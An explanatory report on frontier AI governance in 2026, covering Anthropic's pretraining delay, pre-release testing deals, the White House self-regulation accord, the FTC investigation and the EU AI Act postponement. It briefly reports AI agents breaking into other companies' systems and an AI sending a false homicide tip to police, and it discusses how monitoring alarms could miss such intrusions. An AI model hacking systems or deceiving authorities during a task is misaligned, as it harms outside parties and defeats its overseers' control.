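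### How a six-week delay could come to three days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

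The AI Futures Project estimated that the announced training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A simple calculation, which is not the group's own model, shows how six weeks can shrink so much. Suppose the next Claude would let Anthropic's researchers work s times as fast as the current one does. In 42 days without it, they do work that would take only 42/s days with it, so they lose 42 − 42/s days.

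| Research speed with the new model, compared with the current one | Progress lost in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 6% faster | 2.4 days |
| 50% faster | 14 days |
| Twice as fast | 21 days |

The loss from the delay is small if the current model is nearly as useful as the next one. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and may start a better training run in January than they could have started in November. The loss grows quickly if each new model is a big improvement, so the delay should matter more to someone who expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically.

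The calculation also leaves out competitors. Dangerous capabilities arrive when the first company develops them, so a delay at Anthropic doesn't change the date if OpenAI or Google would have developed them first. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead, a delay that set it back six weeks would postpone the date by only three.

Anthropic's second promise may have more effect. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (Amodei, quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

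Gould and Bostock (2026) added such waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new AI system. These figures are not directly comparable with the two-to-three-day estimate, which concerns a single delay and an earlier milestone.

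Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Both steps are tiny by that standard. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

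If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it was, because they cannot inspect the security work or see what a new model does during its first 14 days. California could enforce the waiting period if Anthropic wrote it into the safety framework that state law requires the company to follow, but its chief executive's essay is not part of that framework.

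### Testing before release

The US testing center, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements provide for government evaluations of models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had held similar agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

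All of these agreements are voluntary, so if testers tell a company that its model is dangerous, the company can fix it, delay it or release it unchanged. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, so the order could not have given officials the full 30 days, though they may have had earlier access under the existing agreement. The order also divided testing among several security agencies, including the NSA, instead of putting CAISI in charge.

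Britain's testing institute also had no power to delay the launch of Fable, even though it found a weakness in the model's safeguards beforehand. American officials who receive a worrying test result can at least ask colleagues to use export controls, as the government did in June. But that order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic says CAISI later judged the safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. The testing agreements therefore had little to do with the only government order that took a model off the market.

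Such an arrangement is hard on companies too, because they can cooperate with every test and still lose their product overnight, without knowing in advance what standard they have to meet. Anthropic has asked for a "durable, transparent process" written into law. The MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before release, would provide one, but Anthropic's draft bill in October would have given officials much less power.

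### Can the public rely on the companies' restraint?

The companies deserve some credit. Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping Mythos from the public for two months, and its partners used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. OpenAI paused training when its own policy required it to. No law required either decision, and a company with no concern for safety could have done much less.

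The companies also behaved better than the theory of competition predicts. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. Axios reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In June, Anthropic had likewise indicated that it would not pause unless others did. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both later slowed parts of their work without an agreement that bound their competitors, so a company can evidently pause for several weeks despite the race.

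| Halt | Length | Who decided when it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to Fable 5, June | 18 days | US government |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models, summer | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, from November | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

Critics rightly reply that a company can reverse such choices whenever it likes, but that isn't always a fault. OpenAI should restart training once its systems are secure, and the government also ended its own restriction within three weeks. The more serious problem is that the company judges whether the danger has passed while it is losing money, and possibly its lead, with every week of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told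 Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI's on-call staff had the same freedom on June 27 that managers used more cautiously in August. The staff made the wrong decision, and the public did not hear of it for two months. A legal duty to stop might not have changed their decision, since they apparently misjudged how serious the alert was. A duty to report the alert promptly would have given someone outside the company a chance to disagree.

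Government control would also lead to mistakes. The June order may have rested on weak evidence, and it cut off every user of a model because of a flaw that Anthropic says was minor. Still, Anthropic could identify the decision, dispute the evidence and negotiate over what would satisfy officials. The public has no comparable way to challenge a company that resumes training too soon. So far, both companies have accepted delays of several weeks for safety, but neither has had to choose between safety and staying at the frontier.

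## The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each asked the US government to regulate frontier AI. On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls, but the accord gives no official the power to stop a model. On several points, it commits the three developers to less than they had publicly offered.

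### What the companies had proposed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published their plans over five weeks ending in mid-July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single American-led body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models that were too dangerous. None proposed a broad crackdown on AI.

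Amodei and Google disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's policy paper proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would certify to this body that a much more capable model was ready for release, but officials would have no general power to block the release.

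OpenAI wanted the existing federal testing center to become the government's main tester. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy papers did not address whether the center should be able to halt a release. The papers are more cautious than Constantin's summary of Altman's plan, so OpenAI may not have settled on a position.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
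| Who checks | A new federal agency, and outside assessors assigned at random | The federal testing center, and independent auditors | Established audit firms, once a year | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| Before release | The agency can test the model | Independent testing | Independent testing, and the developer's own certification | No test required |
| Who can stop a release | The agency, if there is a significant risk of catastrophe | Unclear | Officials have no general power to do so | Only the company |

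Google's proposal resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) urged caution about copying FINRA. The Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An industry body for AI would probably need a government agency to review its harshest penalties too.

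Other companies wanted less oversight than these three. Mark Zuckerberg's policy essay for Meta rejects government review before release, because a delay "even by a month" could end the United States' lead. It doesn't mention external audits, but suggests giving the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, which would inform officials earlier than any test of a finished model. The accord therefore goes further than the essay on audits, but not as far on access.

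Companies also do not always support laws that match their public plans. Anthropic's proposals include an agency that can block a release and assessors whom the developer does not choose. But the draft bill Anthropic was circulating by October would have required officials to go to court before blocking a release, and would have let evaluators certify themselves.

### The four commitments

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes most of the text, each company promises to:

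1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
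4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text ends with the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It sets no date for doing so and does not commit the president or the companies to supporting a bill.

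The accord's controls go further than a release test because they also apply during training. OpenAI had not yet released its agents when they broke into other systems, so a test just before launch would have come too late.

But an auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls do what the company intended, whereas a tester tries to find out what the model can do. If a company set an alarm to go off when an agent contacts more than 100 outside computers without permission, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works every time, even though an agent could do serious damage by breaking into just one computer. Google's proposal has a similar weakness, because its auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own process.

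The accord does not provide for government testing, but this matters less because Trump's June order had already set up a voluntary framework for showing models to officials early, as AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) describes. The accord left that framework in place and voluntary.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. California already required the large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The promise of an outside audit was a larger addition, because neither California's law nor New York's requires one.

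### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. In the German commentary *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert*, Beckedahl (2026) counted about two dozen technology executives around Trump, but only six companies signed the accord.

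The six signatories include all five of the main American frontier developers. Meta signed even though it had no federal testing agreement in May. The two most important companies that did not sign are Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own models and invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, Microsoft proposed that a regulator license both powerful models and the data centres that train them, which is far stricter than anything in the accord.

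### Who hires the auditor and reads the reports

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. The auditor's report goes to the committee of the company's board. The accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to see the report, so a company could receive a very bad one and still release the model without outsiders finding out.

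The accord contains no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but he conceded that it had no legal force. According to Beckedahl, Trump said regulation would come automatically from the Justice Department and the FBI. Those agencies enforce existing law, and no federal law makes it a crime to release a model without an outside audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise found that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

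The four commitments closely resemble the system for checking company accounts, in which managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, and an outside auditor reports to a committee of the board. Companies pay their auditors in that system too, but the law sets common accounting standards, requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and punishes fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors.

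AI auditors have no such inspector. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit them and calls the gap a "giant loophole". Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation. The question is still fair, because an auditor with only six possible clients has a strong reason not to upset the one it depends on.

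### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since negotiated deadlines with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

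The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the period runs from that day, it ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with dangerous uses, and the control of models.

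Within days, the task force made demands that were not in the accord. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites, the White House said that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. The task force added that this process "is not optional", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

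This was a big change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day, although that duty covered training runs and test results, not incidents. It's unclear what would happen to a company that refused. The accord doesn't require reporting, and state officials enforce the state laws that do. The federal government can still pressure a company through contracts, export controls and investigations, as Anthropic had experienced.

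On December 3, the White House published deadlines that the task force and the six companies had agreed on. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column below covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had complied.

| Deadline | Commitment | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only from what the company discloses |
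| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Ask the auditor, if the company names it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Read the roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Only if the company discloses the meeting |

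The dates make the accord more useful, since a company without an auditor on January 1 will clearly have missed a deadline. But Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet all three December deadlines before an auditor has examined any of its controls. The companies will also have set their minimum standards before the task force's 120 days end, so officials may review standards that are already in use.

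The accord's timetable is slow by the industry's standards. OpenAI began selling a new version of Astra after the signing but before the deadline for hiring an auditor.

### The FTC's investigation

In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

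The investigation began in the summer, before the accord, so it was not a response to a breach. It shows that the administration kept the option of legal action while praising the companies for policing themselves. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises outside audits but never has them may be deceiving its customers. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation*, described the FTC as "charged with enforcing" an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the White House.

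This could give the accord some legal force, but only for promises specific enough for the FTC to prove a breach. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but could much more easily prove that it had not hired an auditor by December 31.

The case of Facebook, now Meta, shows that this method can be strong but slow. In 2012, the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy and agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order.

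So an assessor that the company hires can approve controls that have already failed badly. The fine was possible because the 2012 order was legally binding, but it came seven years later. An FTC case is therefore better suited to punishing a company for a past model than to preventing harm from its next one. A threat of investigation may work faster, but officials can also use it to punish a company they dislike, and the administration had already spent much of the year fighting Anthropic.

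### The record of the 2023 commitments

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. Seven companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to President Biden in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments.

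The earlier promises were broader. The companies agreed to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The 2026 accord does not include the promises to test models before release or to report publicly.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight promises to score all 16 companies, relying only on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven scored zero on that promise, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

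These scores measure what companies disclose, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company may protect its weights well but not say how, because a detailed description could help a thief, so the 17% is poor evidence that weights were easy to steal. A good score doesn't prove good conduct either. According to a New York Times report described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems.

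The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, and some might have published the same information anyway. Still, if promises to the White House reliably produced visible results, the average should have been well above 53%.

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The accord mostly does not follow this advice, because the auditors' reports go to the board. Anyone repeating the study in 2027 might have little to score besides the roadmaps.

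The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in other ways. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* objected that the earlier safety tests would be less effective without independent experts to validate them, and an external auditor could provide some of that validation. The accord also has fewer signatories, all of them rich enough to comply, and it has included dates since December.

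### Is self-regulation enough?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This view has a good practical case. The companies signed within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, while Congress had passed no frontier AI law. They can also revise their standards whenever a new model makes the old ones obsolete.

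Frazier, also writing for Cato, would limit new governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Harm to outsiders is a standard example of market failure, so even by Frazier's criteria there is a case for some rule that protects them. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked had not agreed to take part in a test, and OpenAI's customers had no obvious reason to pay more for a model that would not hack strangers.

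Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He is right, since each company designs its controls, hires the auditor and decides what to do about the results. Shortly before the accord, he had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest.

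Wheeler's position allows companies to contribute their expertise. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the companies' offer to help governments set common standards, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. Enforcement matters because companies compete, and without uniform standards some will cut corners and leave others to bear the burden, as Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argued. The accord reduces this danger a little because the leading American developers all made the same promises, but a company with lax controls can keep those promises for less money than a company with strict ones.

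The companies disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg emphasised the several layers of controls and the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". Amodei called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership for the companies accepting responsibility.

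### Why the government asked for less

Regulatory capture does not easily explain why a government would ask companies for less than they had offered. If the three developers had controlled the policy, and their plans were sincere, the accord would have included independent testing before release. Capture by other companies is more plausible, since Meta opposed review before release and Nvidia sells more chips when its customers train more models. The accord also needed six signatures, so it could be no stricter than the most reluctant signatory would accept.

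Trump's own views are a simpler explanation. Hours before the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the race with China has no second place. This fits the theory that rivalry makes governments defer to companies. Deference to the companies' expertise explains the accord less well, because we would expect officials who thought they knew too little to have demanded the auditors' reports.

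The administration also missed an easy way to test the companies' sincerity. In their plans, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for independent testing before release. If the White House had put that in the accord, the companies would have had to sign it or explain publicly why they had changed their minds.

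## The European Union's postponement of its AI Act

The EU already has a binding law on frontier models, while Congress was still debating one in December 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed a large part of its law, the AI Act, by at least a year. The postponed part mostly covers uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The duties on companies that develop frontier models stayed in place, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, as scheduled. The postponement is therefore weaker evidence of deference to frontier developers than it looks. Developers had more success in 2025, while experts were writing a code of practice for complying with the Act.

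### Two sets of duties

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can do many different tasks, which covers every frontier model. A developer that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, explains.

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*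 (McNeil, 2026). These duties have applied since August 2025, including to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU.

The other set of duties covers high-risk uses. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists examples including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices and cars. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the systems meet the rules. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, most of these duties fall on the software company, not on Anthropic. A frontier developer has these duties only if it supplies a high-risk system itself.

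### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the three powers it gained in August:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, using outside experts and access to the source code.
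3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a company just for withholding documents or access. A company under investigation may offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. No official can do this with the promises in the White House accord.

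Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate a model before its release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a verdict. Until August 2027, the office also cannot use these powers on models that were on the market before August 2025, according to Verdict. This delay matters less, because the leading developers have since released much more capable models.

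Staffing is a bigger limit. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 employees in July 2026, with 38 in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team. McNeil wrote that it was adding 38 more, but Soares found that those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

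### How the code of practice changed

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the legislative process and left the provisions underspecified. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of a code of practice. Work began in September 2024. After three drafts, the Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, two months late.

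More than 1,000 people and organisations applied to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, but they did not have equal access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, found that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies on the reported list, nearly half, were American. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and could not unmute themselves.

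Google correctly complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, but one private workshop with the chairs probably gives a participant more influence than many questions in a crowded online meeting.

The investigation compared the second and third drafts, and found several changes that companies had requested.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that every developer must assess | A risk to consider in some circumstances |
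| Datasets from other companies | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibit it | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination, which is good evidence that they coordinated but doesn't prove that their request caused the change. The drafters said they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But "reasonable efforts" is less clear than the rule it replaced, so simplification doesn't explain that edit well.

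Because the code was voluntary, companies had a strong bargaining position. One participant from civil society told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". The drafters therefore had a reason to concede enough to get companies to sign. The White House accord is similar, except that a company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act.

Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes their complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and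 summarised comments, so they could have influenced what the drafters read, but they apparently did not write the rules.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) warned that a few American companies were again getting privileged access as the drafting ended. The published code's safety chapter still commits a developer to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the developer judges the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment covers training as well as release, which makes it broader than most American rules. However, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under California's law.

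The main changes that the investigation traced to lobbying concerned discrimination and copyright. A participant who worked on AI governance said companies had also resisted external evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. So the lobbying may have affected what data companies can train on more than how they handle catastrophic risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", refused to sign. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the code would still be valuable for other governments working out how to regulate AI.

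### From proposal to postponement

The Commission proposed the postponement on November 19, 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems until the technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states failed to agree in late April 2026 but reached a deal on May 7 after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendments entered into force on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied.

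The final law uses fixed dates. Companies therefore get the whole delay even if the standards are ready sooner.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Duties from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
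| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Sexual images of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Ban from December 2, 2026 |

The delay will have some permanent effects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable. Software that changes often will benefit less from this exemption.

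The amendments also changed the substance of some rules. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery law. They narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI whose only purpose is convenience or efficiency. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the Act had required them to ensure it.

The Omnibus also increased Brussels' supervision of frontier developers. It gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose supplier belongs to the same group as the model's developer, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Developers gained one small concession: the amendments removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice through a formal legal act. The official explanation is that the code has too little legal effect to need one.

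### Why the EU postponed the rules

The European Union says it postponed the rules because preparations were late. The technical standards were not ready. These turn a general duty, such as keeping adequate logs, into specific requirements that a company can build to and an inspector can check. Many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules were not ready either. Only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

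The late standards are a good reason for a delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what the rules required. They don't justify permanent changes such as the narrower definition of a safety component and the relaxed duty on staff training. The official text states that the amendments don't reduce protection, but people who apply for a job or a loan before December 2027 will have less protection than they would have had under the original Act.

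Industry may share responsibility for the late standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that technology companies were heavily represented in the bodies that write the standards. Their presence gives them influence over the content, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately slowed the work.

More than 160 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter about the Act's costs and legal risks, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). Later, in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to delay the duties for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models by two years. The Commission refused at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, it proposed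 a delay for high-risk uses but not for general-purpose models.

The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying also rose, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025. These totals cover lobbying on every digital law, so they can't show how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act or what that lobbying achieved.

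A companion proposal from November 2025 would let developers train AI on personal data without asking people first, unless those people object. CCIA, the trade group that campaigned for overriding American state laws, had asked for legal certainty about this. The change would help frontier developers far more than the high-risk delay does, and it is the best evidence in the package that their lobbying worked. But the Commission also wanted more AI development in Europe, so it might have proposed the change anyway.

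The US government also applied pressure. In February 2025, the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. That April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code of practice (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*) and reportedly suggested pausing the Act. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". US pressure should have been strongest on the rules for general-purpose models, because most of the leading developers are American. Those rules survived, so the pressure is a poor explanation for the Omnibus, although it may make the Commission more reluctant to use its new powers.

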